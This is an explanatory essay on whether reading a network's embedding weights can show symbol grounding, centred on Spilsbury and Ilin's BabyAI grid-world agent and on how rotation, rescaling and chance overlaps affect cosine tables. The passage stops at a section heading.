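# Whether inspecting learned weights can establish symbol grounding in language models

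## What symbol grounding is, and what a claim to have found it asserts

Symbol grounding is the connection between a symbol, such as a word, and the thing or property it stands for, when that connection does not depend on an outside interpreter. The printed word "red", for example, is connected to the colour only through a reader who knows English. Cognitive scientists have long asked whether a machine that handles the word has any connection of its own to the colour. Language models have revived the question because they write fluently about colours after learning from text.

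Some researchers look inside the trained network for the connection between words and what they refer to. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, and if the numbers for the word "red" line up with those for the colour red, that alignment looks like a good candidate for the connection. In *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, Spilsbury and Ilin (2022) studied a small agent that follows instructions in a grid world, and inferred from its learned numbers that it had learned the meaning of its words. How much that conclusion asserts depends on what "grounding" means.

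### Harnad's problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the standard statement of the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He described a symbol system as a set of physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, that are combined and recombined according to explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes, not their meanings. People can still interpret the whole system as being about something, but that interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as it is with the sentences in a book. Harnad asked what could make the meaning belong to the system itself.

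Harnad's example is a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone. Every word leads to a definition in Chinese, and the words of that definition lead only to more Chinese definitions. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists manage something similar with ancient languages by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. In a second version, the learner has no first language, and Harnad considered that task impossible. He added in a footnote that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help.

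Only a small number of words may need grounding from outside the dictionary. Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, treats a dictionary as a network with arrows running from defining words to the words they define. The smallest set from which definitions can reach all the other words contains on the order of 1,000 words. Someone who knew what those words stood for could learn the rest by reading definitions, but someone who knew none of them would be in the same position as the learner of Chinese.

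In the 1990 paper, Harnad proposed grounding symbols in the senses. A system would first form "iconic" representations, which are analog copies of what objects project onto its sensory surfaces. From these it would extract "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that distinguish, for example, horses from things that might be confused with them. The name "horse" then attaches to the category. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded in this way, "zebra" can be grounded through the description "horse with stripes", and a person who had never seen a zebra could recognise one. Harnad suggested neural networks as the mechanism for learning the features.

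In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object that tying a word to a sensory representation links one representation to another and leaves open how the sensory representation connects to the world. They call this connection to the world "referential grounding."

### Weights, activations and embeddings

Harnad raised the problem in 1990 about programs that manipulate discrete symbols, whereas current language models are neural networks, which compute with lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a version of the problem applies to them too, because a list of numbers is on its face no more connected to the world than a Chinese character is.

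The weights of a network are numbers that it learns in training and that stay fixed when it is used. Activations are the numbers it computes from its weights for each input. If a user types "the red ball" and then "the blue key", the activations change while the weights stay the same. According to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts methods for studying model internals for use by non-experts, a language model has only its weights and the prompt text available in each run.

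An embedding is the learned list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word inside a network. Some networks also learn embeddings for attributes of objects, such as a colour or a shape. These embeddings are weights, so a relation between two of them does not depend on any particular input text, and it influences everything the model computes. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gives this as a reason to study them.

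To compare two vectors, one can take their dot product by multiplying the entries in the same position and adding the results. The dot product is zero when the vectors are at right angles and positive when they point in broadly the same direction. It also grows with the length of the vectors. In the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing*, Singh (2024) gives this bias as the reason for using the cosine instead. The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

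Take a made-up network whose embeddings have only two numbers each. (The grid-world agent's have 32.) The word "red" has the embedding (2, 1), with length 2.24. The network also has embeddings for three attributes:

| Attribute | Embedding | Length | Dot product with "red" | Cosine with "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour red | (4, 2) | 4.47 | 10 | 1.00 |
| colour blue | (−1, 2) | 2.24 | 0 | 0.00 |
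| shape box | (6, −2) | 6.32 | 10 | 0.71 |

For the colour red the dot product is 2×4 + 1×2 = 10. For the box it is 2×6 + 1×(−2), which is also 10, so by this measure the word matches the colour and the shape equally well. The box scores as high only because its vector is long. The cosine is higher for the colour red, but it still shows a sizeable link between "red" and boxes, as one would expect if many of the red objects in training were boxes.

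### What a language model learns from

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the probability of a sequence as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Training changes these conditional probabilities. The model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. If the text reads "the ripe tomato was red" and the model gave "red" a probability of 0.1 after "the ripe tomato was", the adjustment raises that probability.

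Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors. The closeness of two vectors therefore reflects how people use the words alongside other words. For example, "red" and "blue" can both complete "she painted the door", so their vectors are likely to be close even though the words stand for different colours.

An agent that acts in a world receives observations of its surroundings as well as instructions, and must act on both. The grid-world agent receives a sentence such as "go to the red ball" together with a grid in which integers give each object's type and colour. It therefore has one set of embeddings for words and another for attributes. A researcher can compare the two sets, which isn't possible for a model trained only on text because it has only the first.

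Researchers disagree about whether such a model can have grounding. In his 2025 article, Harnad argues that it has none. It lacks senses, and it cannot get grounding from definitions because they help only a learner who already has some grounded words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models, particularly those further trained on human feedback, can have referential grounding without a body or a camera.

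### Three claims about the word "red"

A statement that a network has "grounded" the word "red" can amount to any of three claims, and they call for different evidence.

The *correspondence claim* is that the weights pair each word with the right attribute. To check it for "red", one computes the cosine between the embedding of "red" and the embedding of every attribute. The cosine should be high for the colour red and near zero for everything else. The comparison needs a truth table, a known list of which word goes with which attribute. In the two-dimensional example, the colour red correctly ranks highest for "red", but the cosine for boxes is 0.71 when it should be near zero. All of this evidence comes from stored numbers, so one can collect it without running the model.

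The *use claim* is that the model's behaviour depends on that pairing, including in new cases. A researcher could test this by swapping the embeddings of the colours red and blue inside the agent and then asking for the red ball. If the agent's behaviour depends on the pairing, it should head for the blue one. To test a new case, the researcher could ask for a red ball when the training instructions included red boxes and blue balls but never a red ball.

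*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of evidence for use. The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions of a scene and one for speech, so that a model could not link them by their spelling. They then measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word, for 100 common nouns. The spoken word "book" had lower surprisal when the scene contained the token for a book than when it contained another object, such as a toy. Simple counts of which tokens occur together could not fully account for the difference. The models' predictions drew on a learned link between the scene token and the spoken word.

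A network can encode a correspondence between words and attributes without using it. Imagine an agent with a flawless table of words and attributes, but whose movements depend on another part of the network that recognises whole instructions. Scrambling the table would not change the agent's behaviour. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, makes the general point that a critic can dismiss a representation as epiphenomenal, a by-product with no effect on behaviour, unless there is evidence that it has one.

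The *reference claim* is that the model's word is about the thing in the world, regardless of how anyone interprets it. Evidence for it would have to show that something connects the model's "red" to red things, and that this connection would exist even if no one ever read the model's output. There is no agreed test for this. In his 1990 paper, Harnad requires a system that can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière look to the causal history that connects a model's internal states with the world, and philosophers have other theories of reference.

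An agent can use a word correctly without the word referring to anything, or at least without its use settling what the word refers to. In the grid world a colour is an integer, and the word "red" leads the agent to cells that contain a certain integer. Suppose the programmers decide that this integer stands for a sour taste, and change only the documentation. The agent makes the same moves as before, on new combinations as well as old ones, and its behaviour still depends on the pairing. It is hard to see what in the agent made "red" refer to a colour rather than a taste in the first place.

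### Why researchers look at weights as well as behaviour

Watching an agent follow familiar instructions that contain "red" doesn't show whether it has learned the word itself. The grid world has six colours and three types of object, which make 18 phrases like "red ball". One agent could learn the 18 phrases as wholes and have nothing that corresponds to "red" by itself, while another could learn the words separately and need only nine entries. If training covers all 18 phrases, both agents do equally well on them.

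Spilsbury and Ilin raise this possibility, and one of the standard designs they tested seems to show something like it. That design, FiLM, uses the instruction to adjust how the network processes visual input. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.983 at locating the goal for combinations of colour and object that appeared in training, but 0.015 for new combinations of familiar colours and objects.

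The same ambiguity affects much larger systems. Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported that models with success rates above 90% on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, could drop to 0% when the tasks changed. Replacing the instruction with random letters left the movements almost unchanged. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a model instructed to pick up the butter still picked up the alphabet soup from its original task. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never received instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tasks, against 47.8% for the version that did.

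Zhou and colleagues interpret their results as rote memorisation, but later work suggests something less crude. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which corrected how the benchmark delivers instructions to the models, describes two policies that could each produce a high score. A grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to in the present scene and acts on that. An instruction-keyed lookup finds the most similar training instruction and selects the movements that went with it. If each training instruction always goes with one narrow family of movements, both policies can fit the demonstrations equally well, and more demonstrations of the same sort will not distinguish between them.

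When Chen and colleagues ran 381 altered tasks on the robot model π0.5, 69% of the attempts followed a behaviour from training. The instructions had some effect, since changing them sometimes triggered a different trained task. The camera input also mattered, and the arm followed a target that the researchers moved by 10 cm. But in nine trials where they swapped the objects and also shifted them, the arm always reached for the object that had taken the target's place, instead of the one the instruction named.

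Rewording an instruction is a limited test of grounding, because a lookup that picks the nearest familiar instruction would also pass it. Failure is more informative, since it suggests that a model depends on exact wording. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) found that a new name for the object sharply lowered the success of some robot models, while the success of π0.5 and one other barely changed.

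Better behavioural tests exist, but each covers only the cases someone thought to try, and passing one doesn't establish how the model did it. Pavlick draws on the distinction in cognitive science between performance and competence, where learning about competence requires examining the representations and processes behind performance. Word and attribute embeddings are an attractive place to start because they stay fixed after training, and a single table of cosines compares every word with every attribute. If an agent had stored "red ball" only as a whole, its embedding of "red" need not align with the colour red, so a clean match for each separate word would be some evidence that the agent had learned the parts.

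## A grid-world agent whose word meanings were read from its weights

Spilsbury and Ilin reported a match of this kind in an agent they built at Aalto University in Finland. Their main aim was to build an agent that could learn, from few demonstrations, to follow instructions that combine familiar words in new ways. They examined the weights in a short passage near the end of the paper, to explain why the agent did well.

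### The task

BabyAI is a set of simulated grid worlds in which an agent receives instructions in a small, artificial subset of English. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (*BabyAI*, 2018) divided it into 19 levels and supplied a hand-written program, the bot, which can solve all of them and so produce demonstrations for a learner to copy. One level has a single object in the room, so an agent can pass it without understanding language. Spilsbury and Ilin chose GoToLocal, a level whose room contains several objects and whose instruction names one of them, as in "go to the red box" or "go to a grey key".

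Every object is a ball, a box or a key, in red, green, blue, purple, yellow or grey. To succeed, the agent must face the right object and signal that it is done within 64 steps. Signalling in front of the wrong cell ends the attempt with no reward, so the agent cannot succeed by ignoring the instruction and visiting every object in turn.

The grid has 8 by 8 cells, including the walls. In the original BabyAI, the agent observes only a 7-by-7 area in front of it. Spilsbury and Ilin gave it the whole grid because planning a route through cells that the agent cannot observe is a separate hard problem.

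Each cell has three integers, one for an object's type, one for its colour and one for whatever the agent is holding. In the current version of the software, a red box is 7 in the type channel and 0 in the colour channel (Farama Foundation, *Source code for minigrid.core.constants*). The number 5 stands for a key in the type channel and for grey in the colour channel. The network learns separate embeddings for each channel.

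The agent therefore doesn't have to work out from an image that objects have a colour and a shape, or that the two vary independently. Spilsbury and Ilin call this a strong assumption. It removes much of what one might expect learning the word "red" to involve.

To test new combinations, they removed one type of object for each colour from the training instructions:

| | Red | Green | Blue | Purple | Yellow | Grey |
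|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | held out | training | training | held out | training | training |
| Box | training | held out | training | training | training | held out |
| Key | training | training | held out | training | held out | training |

Every word still occurs in training. For example, the agent gets instructions about red boxes, red keys and green balls, but none about red balls. Counting both the "a" and "the" versions, there are 36 possible instructions, with 24 for training and 12 held out. The bot supplied 10,000 demonstrations for each.

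This split removes instructions from training but not objects. BabyAI fills its rooms with distractors of any type and colour, and Spilsbury and Ilin don't describe filtering them. So a red ball could have stood in a training room as something to walk around, even though the agent wasn't sent to one until test time.

### How the agent scores a cell

The agent has a goal finder, which gives each cell a score between 0 and 1 for how well its contents fit the instruction, and a planner, which uses the scores to choose moves. To keep the agent from learning "red ball" only as a whole, Spilsbury and Ilin built word-by-word matching into the goal finder, which they call Sparse Factored Attention.

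The score of a cell is

score = ∏ₐ σ( α · Σ_w cos(a, w) + β )

where *a* runs over the attributes of the cell and *w* over the words of the instruction. The calculation begins with one attribute, for example the colour. The goal finder takes the cosine between the embedding of that colour and the embedding of each word in the instruction, and adds these cosines up. It multiplies the sum by α and adds β, two learned numbers that are the same for all words and attributes. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The goal finder does the same for the type of object, then multiplies the two numbers together.

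Suppose the instruction is "go to the red box", with made-up values of α = 10 and β = −5 and perfect embeddings, where each word has a cosine of 1 with its own attribute and 0 with all others. For a cell with a red box, the type "box" has a cosine of 1 with the word "box" and 0 with the other four words, so the sum is 1 and the sigmoid of 10×1 − 5 = 5 is 0.993. The colour also gives 0.993, so the cell's score is the product, about 0.99. For a blue box, the type still gives 0.993, but no word in the instruction matches the colour, which gives the sigmoid of −5, or 0.007. The cell's score is therefore about 0.007.

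If the embedding of "box" also has a cosine of 0.3 with the colour blue, the sum for the colour of the blue box rises from 0 to 0.3, and the sigmoid output is σ(10 × 0.3 − 5) = σ(−2) ≈ 0.119.

| Object in the cell | Score with perfect embeddings | Score with a stray link of 0.3 between "box" and blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red box | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blue box | 0.007 | 0.12 |
| Red ball | 0.007 | 0.007 |
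| Blue ball | 0.00004 | 0.0008 |

The stray link raises the blue box's score about 18-fold, although the red box still scores far higher. The harm a link does depends on α and β as well as on its size. With α = 20 and β = −10, the same cosine of 0.3 would give the blue box a score of only 0.02. Spilsbury and Ilin don't report the values their agent learned, so readers can't calculate from a cosine alone how much a link would mislead the goal finder.

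Multiplying the two numbers makes the score work like a logical "and", since a cell needs both the right type and the right colour to score high. The paper is unclear about whether the product also includes the third channel, for the object in the agent's hands. The example leaves this channel out because a channel that matches no word in the instruction would pull every cell's score towards zero.

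Spilsbury and Ilin added a sparsity penalty to the training loss to discourage stray links. The penalty is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the cosines between attribute embeddings and word embeddings. The nine colour and object words and the nine colours and object types form a table of 81 cosines, of which 9 should be 1 and 72 should be 0. Words such as "go" and "the" add rows that should contain only zeros. A correct link reduces the rest of the loss by more than it adds in penalty, because the agent cannot find goals without it, but a stray link often doesn't.

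The penalty applies to the whole table at every step of training, including pairs that are absent from the current examples. Spilsbury and Ilin chose this over penalising the scores of cells because it makes "no relation" the default for every pair, however often the objects appear in the training rooms. They don't give the value of λ in the paper, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for it in their released source code. Without it, one can't tell how strong the penalty had to be to produce a clean table.

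### Training without marked goals

The demonstrations contain observations and moves but do not mark which cell is the goal. Spilsbury and Ilin got around this by noticing that two demonstrations of "go to the red box" may take place in very different rooms, but both end with the agent facing a red box.

They used this to train a discriminator, a network that takes an observation and an instruction and estimates whether the agent has reached the goal. The discriminator combines the goal finder with a second network, the mask, which gives each cell a weight. The weights add up to 1. The discriminator multiplies each cell's score by its weight and adds up the results. If the mask puts all its weight on the cell in front of the agent, the output is that cell's score.

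For each training example, the procedure draws two instructions, such as "go to the red box" and "go to the blue ball", and takes the final states of two demonstrations of the first and one of the second. Pairing "go to the red box" with a final state from one of its own demonstrations gives a true example, and pairing it with the final state of the blue-ball demonstration gives a false one. Occasionally, the procedure uses an earlier state instead of the final one in a false example, so that the discriminator also gets states in which the agent has not reached any object.

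A wrong output could come from either the mask or the goal finder, so the loss has a second term that trains the mask. This term compares the parts that the mask selects from two final states. Those parts should be similar if both states come from the same instruction, and different otherwise.

The labels are slightly noisy because the procedure treats "go to a red key" and "go to the red key" as different goals, so it sometimes presents a red key as a negative example of a red key. With 24 training instructions, there is a 1 in 23 chance, or about 4%, that the second instruction drawn differs from the first only in its article. Spilsbury and Ilin knew about the problem and chose a loss for the mask that was less sensitive to it.

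After this stage, Spilsbury and Ilin froze the goal finder and trained the planner to imitate the bot. The planner repeatedly spreads value from high-scoring cells to their neighbours, using a learned factor for how well value passes through each cell. Another network then estimates the value of each possible action. They had first tried to train everything together, but the outcome depended heavily on the random numbers used to start training.

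Separating the two parts seems reasonable for tasks of this sort. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, studied a related grid-world benchmark with longer instructions. When they told their model which cell was the target, it produced the right moves 99.9% of the time, even on kinds of instruction they had kept out of training, so nearly all the difficulty lay in finding the target.

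### Results on the held-out combinations

Spilsbury and Ilin compared five designs for the goal finder. FiLM and the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can mix information about all the words and attributes. Sparse Attention has the sparsity penalty but joins a cell's attributes into a single vector before comparing it with the words. Factored Attention keeps the attributes separate but has no sparsity penalty. Sparse Factored Attention keeps the attributes separate and has the penalty.

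They measured performance with a "soft F1" score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision here is the share of the total score on the grid that falls on goal cells, and recall is the average score of the goal cells. In the made-up example, a room with one red box and one blue box would give a soft F1 of 0.99 with perfect embeddings and 0.94 with the stray link.

| Design | Combinations seen in training | Held-out combinations |
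|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Sparse Attention | 0.974 | 0.069 |
| Factored Attention | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Sparse Factored Attention | 0.951 | 0.951 |

Sparse Factored Attention was the only design that did as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. Three other designs did somewhat better on familiar combinations, including the Transformer, which had a perfect score.

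Factored Attention differs from this design only in lacking the penalty, so it is the most useful comparison for judging the penalty's effect. Adding the penalty raised the score on held-out combinations from 0.739 to 0.951, far more than the margin of error of about 0.03. Keeping the attributes separate matters at least as much. Sparse Attention, which has the penalty but doesn't separate attributes, almost completely failed on new combinations. Its penalty applies to links between a word and a whole object. No training instruction requires a link between "key" and a blue key, so the penalty pushes that link towards zero, and the agent cannot find a blue key when asked for one.

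To get these scores, Spilsbury and Ilin trained each design with ten amounts of data and ten random starting points. They kept the ten best checkpoints (saved copies of the network) by performance on familiar combinations, then took the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the values. The Transformer's 0.799 therefore includes runs on very little data.

The amount of data made a large difference in tests of how often the complete agent carried out the instruction. With 50 demonstrations per instruction, the agent did about as well on familiar combinations as the FiLM and Transformer baselines did at their best, with 2,500. It did equally well on held-out combinations, where both baselines did worse, though the Transformer still succeeded fairly often when it had many demonstrations. FiLM was a sensible baseline because it closely follows the agent that Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert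 and colleagues (2020), in *BabyAI 1.1*, used to raise success on BabyAI's hardest level from 77% to 90.4%.

Spilsbury and Ilin's totals for these results appear to be slightly off. In a figure caption, they multiply by 18 training goals to get 900 demonstrations for their agent and 45,000 for the baselines. But the split in their appendix leaves 24 training instructions, which fits the sizes of their validation sets. Eighteen is the number of combinations of colour and type, including the held-out ones. With 24, the totals would be 1,200 and 60,000. The ratio is still 50 to 1, so the error doesn't affect the argument.

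For comparison, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that their original agent needed between 148,500 and 193,200 demonstrations to reach 99% success on GoToLocal. That agent saw only part of the room, so Spilsbury and Ilin trained their baselines from scratch with the full grid visible.

The agent needed fewer demonstrations but not less computation. Its goal finder trained for 200,000 steps, with 1,024 examples in each, before the planner began its own 70,000. Spilsbury and Ilin acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure efficiency on a fixed set of demonstrations, because a network can keep improving slightly on the same data, and that they used their own judgement about when to stop.

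### What they found in the weights

This goal finder consists of the embeddings, α and β, which are enough to calculate the score of any cell for any instruction by hand. Most networks have many layers between the embeddings and the output, so a table of cosines leaves out much of what they compute. The goal finder has no such layers, which makes it an unusually favourable case for reading a network's weights.

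Spilsbury and Ilin plotted the cosines for the three attention designs as heatmaps of words against attributes. For Sparse Attention, where the attributes are whole objects, the held-out combinations have little weight, in line with the model's failure on them. For Factored Attention, the correct links are present but weaker, and they vary between runs. There are also stray links, including some from "box" to yellow and to blue, and the link to blue was stronger in some runs than in others. For Sparse Factored Attention, each word lines up with its own attribute and the remaining entries are close to zero.

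The two stray links may come from how Spilsbury and Ilin divided the instructions. They held out green and grey boxes, so the boxes the agent had to find in training were all red, blue, purple or yellow. Half of the blue objects it had to find were boxes, compared with a third if nothing had been held out. An agent could learn a link between "box" and blue from this imbalance. But four of the six colours have the same imbalance, so two examples are weak evidence for this explanation.

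They concluded from the clean table that they could be much more confident that the model "has actually learned the symbol grounding and the meaning of the words". They limited this claim to the words as they relate to cell attributes in the environment.

The heatmaps bear most directly on the correspondence claim, that the weights pair each word with the right attribute. They support it well, though less precisely than the results on held-out combinations support the claim about the agent's performance. Spilsbury and Ilin call this part of their work a qualitative evaluation and give no score for it, so readers have to judge the match from the shading. They do not report, for example, how many words had their highest cosine with the correct attribute, or the largest cosine between a word and an incorrect one.

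The picture also shows an average, the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the values and so can hide a fault that occurs in a minority of runs. If 20 runs out of 100 had a stray link of 0.3 and the other 80 had none, the ordinary mean would be 0.06 and the interquartile mean would be zero. Spilsbury and Ilin report that the table varied very little between checkpoints, which makes a hidden fault less likely, but they don't show the variation.

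The best evidence for the use claim, that behaviour depends on the pairing, is the agent's success on held-out combinations together with its design. The words of the instruction reach the planner only through the scores, which depend only on the cosines, α and β. The swap of red and blue suggested in section 1 would therefore send the agent to the wrong colour. Spilsbury and Ilin did not try the swap, an omission that would be serious in a network with several routes from the words to the actions but seems minor here.

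The same design limits what we can conclude from the clean table. Section 1's imaginary agent, which stores "red ball" as a whole, cannot exist in this architecture because the goal finder has nowhere to put a phrase. Spilsbury and Ilin designed the agent to match words with attributes one at a time, so training determined only which word went with which attribute. Once the nine correct links are in place and the rest are near zero, all 18 combinations work, including the six that the agent was never sent to. The heatmap is therefore not evidence that the network learned on its own to treat words as separate units.

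None of the experiments address the reference claim, that the agent's "red" is about red things regardless of how anyone interprets it. The attributes in the table are embeddings of integer codes, and the qualification about cell attributes suggests that Spilsbury and Ilin did not intend to make claims about anything beyond those attributes.

They tested one level of one environment with one choice of held-out combinations. They expected other choices made on the same principle to give similar results, but did not check. Their method does not work for compound instructions, such as going to one object and then another.

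### Later work

There seems to be no published replication of the experiment. The closest parallel is by Sikarwar and colleagues, who designed a simplified task in which a model has to find an object from a description. A transformer with one attention layer and one attention head, the component that compares one item with another, learned to handle new combinations of attributes. The researchers then derived a mathematical account of its computations from the learned network. Their model was also very small, but it was a stripped-down version of a standard architecture, so it is somewhat better evidence that one can read such pairings from a network not designed to make them readable.

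Other agents have learned to handle new combinations without such a table. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (2023), three navigation agents trained on 20 combinations of colour and shape gradually learned to reach the targets for 5 held-out ones. For example, an agent that had practised with "black cube" and "red sphere" could find a black sphere. However, the robot policies in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) could fail on new combinations of instructions even when every part had occurred in training. A little more training on a broader range of combinations helped substantially, which suggests that the robots had the skills but had not learned which instructions called for them.

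Spilsbury and Ilin moved on to gSCAN, a benchmark that adds verbs and adverbs to the grid world. *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) reports that a plain Transformer trained on about 360,000 demonstrations succeeded 96% of the time when the target was a red square, a combination held out of training. This fits the earlier finding that Transformers can generalise to new combinations of attributes if they have enough data. The same model succeeded only 22% of the time when a familiar verb and adverb, "pull" and "while spinning", called for a new sequence of actions. Giving it worked examples for the same room, generated by other networks, raised this to 80%.

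In an earlier paper on gSCAN, *Meta-Learning from Demonstrations Improves Compositional Generalization*, Spilsbury and Ilin (2022) trained an agent in a way that rules out the kind of reading they did on BabyAI. They shuffled the code numbers of the words and the attributes in every training episode. The number that stood for "red" in one episode could stand for another word in the next, so the agent had to work out the pairing each time from a few examples. Such an agent can match words with attributes correctly, but it does so in its activations, and its weights contain no fixed embedding of "red" to compare with the colour.

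## Which weights to compare, and how to score the match

Spilsbury and Ilin judged the match between words and attributes by eye from a heatmap. To measure the match, a researcher needs to choose which numbers to compare and know how good a match could arise by chance.

For an agent with separate embeddings for words and attributes, the natural starting point is the *embedding product*, the table of dot products between every word embedding and every attribute embedding. Scaling each vector to length one first gives the "normalized" product, whose entries are cosines. The two tables can give different results, and which one to trust depends on how the network uses the vectors.

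### Rotation

In a network that uses its embeddings only through dot products, one can rotate all the vectors together without changing anything the network does. The individual numbers in each vector are therefore arbitrary, so looking for a shared coordinate is not a reliable substitute for the table, even if one number is large for both the word "red" and the colour red, small for everything else, and so appears to stand for redness.

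Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 1) and an attribute has (1, 0), so that their dot product is 1. A quarter turn anticlockwise takes the word to (−1, 1) and the attribute to (0, 1). The dot product is now −1×0 + 1×1, which is still 1, but the attribute's only non-zero number has moved from the first position to the second. The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector as it is, so

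(Rw) · (Ra) = wᵀRᵀRa = wᵀa = w · a

for every word *w* and attribute *a*. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so the cosines stay the same too.

Training starts from random numbers, and the loss is the same for every rotation of a solution. Two runs can therefore learn the same pairing with different coordinates. A researcher can compare their tables of dot products, but averaging their embeddings would mix unrelated numbers. Rotating a solution can change the loss if another part of the network treats the coordinates separately, for example by setting every negative number to zero.

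### Rescaling

Rescaling a coordinate in opposite directions for words and attributes can also change their cosines without changing their dot products. The same word (1, 1) and attribute (1, 0) have a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 0.71. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10 in every word embedding and divide it by 10 in every attribute embedding, the word becomes (10, 1) and the attribute becomes (0.1, 0). Their dot product is still 1, but their cosine is now 0.995.

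The effect is more troubling with two attributes. Let the word be "red", and let the colour red have the embedding (1, 0) and the shape box (0, 1):

| Version | "red" | Colour red | Box | Both dot products | Cosine with colour red | Cosine with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| First coordinate rescaled | (10, 1) | (0.1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
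| Second coordinate rescaled | (1, 10) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

A network that computes with dot products behaves identically in all three versions, and it links "red" to boxes as strongly as to the colour. But the cosines look like a clean match with the right attribute in the second row and with the wrong one in the third.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out when this happens in recommender systems, which learn one vector for each user and one for each item. They studied linear models trained to reproduce a record of which users had chosen which items. If the training penalty applies only to the products of the two sets of vectors, every rescaling of a solution is equally good, and the cosines depend on which one the training procedure happens to produce. In an extreme case, a permissible rescaling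 gave every item a cosine of zero with every other item. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, and three reasonable rescalings of one solution gave very different results for which items were similar.

Rescaling distorts comparisons between two tables, such as words with attributes, less than comparisons within one. In the formula that Steck and colleagues derive for a user and an item, rescaling affects the cosine only through the lengths of the two vectors. Lengths are positive, so a dot product of zero still gives a cosine of zero, and a positive one never gives a negative cosine. If a network has learned no link between "red" and boxes, rescaling cannot create one, though it can change the sizes and order of existing links. Within one table, rescaling can make two unrelated words look similar. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles,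 but multiplying their first coordinates by 10 raises their cosine to 0.98.

Some training methods remove the freedom to rescale. Steck and colleagues show that penalizing the size of each table separately leaves only one solution, apart from rotations, because stretching a table increases its penalty. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, has a similar effect. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They expect the problem to be at least as bad in deep networks, where different layers can have different penalties, but they tested only linear models.

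Another remedy is to train the network on cosines. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) stresses that the vectors must be normalized during training. Scaling the finished vectors to length one is not enough, because their directions already reflect any stretching that occurred during training.

Spilsbury and Ilin's goal finder meets this condition because it calculates each cell's score from cosines. Stretching one coordinate would change the cosines, and therefore the scores and the training loss. Rotating all the vectors, or lengthening any single vector, changes neither the scores nor the table. Steck and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't apply to the grid-world heatmaps.

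The scores still don't fully determine the cosines, because the goal finder multiplies the sum of the cosines by the learned number α. Halving every cosine and doubling α would give the same scores, so the size of an entry relative to the rest of the table is more informative than its absolute size.

The general rule is to compare the quantity that the network computes. In section 1's example, the length of the box's long vector affects the output if the network uses dot products, so switching to cosines would hide a real link. The length should be ignored if the network uses cosines, because it then has no effect. In a transformer, further weights lie between the embeddings and the output, so a researcher has to include them in the product, as the section on text-only models explains.

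### How large an entry can be by luck

Trained tables rarely contain exact zeros, so one needs to know how far from zero an entry can be without meaning anything.

The cosine between two random vectors gives a baseline for scoring a match. Two random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular when there are more dimensions. In *d* dimensions, the average absolute value of their cosine is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.14 for the grid-world agent's 32 dimensions and 0.03 for 768, a typical number for a small language model.

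Individual entries can be much larger than the average. In 32 dimensions, about 9% of random pairs have a cosine above 0.3 or below −0.3. A 9-by-9 table of random cosines would contain about seven such entries, and its largest would typically be about 0.45. The stray link of 0.3 between "box" and blue in section 2's example could therefore be left over from the random starting weights. If so, it would still mislead the goal finder, but it would not be evidence that the agent had learned anything false about boxes.

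The best match expected by chance also rises with the number of comparisons. In 768 dimensions, the largest cosine in a random 9-by-9 table would be only about 0.1, but the best chance match between one word and 50,000 others has a cosine of about 0.15, five times the average.

Training can remove these leftover overlaps if there are enough dimensions. A 32-dimensional space can hold up to 32 directions at right angles to one another, and nine word-attribute pairs need only nine, so the grid-world agent can have a perfect table. In a language model with 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, no amount of training can put all the token embeddings at right angles, because at most 768 of them can be.

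### Interference weights

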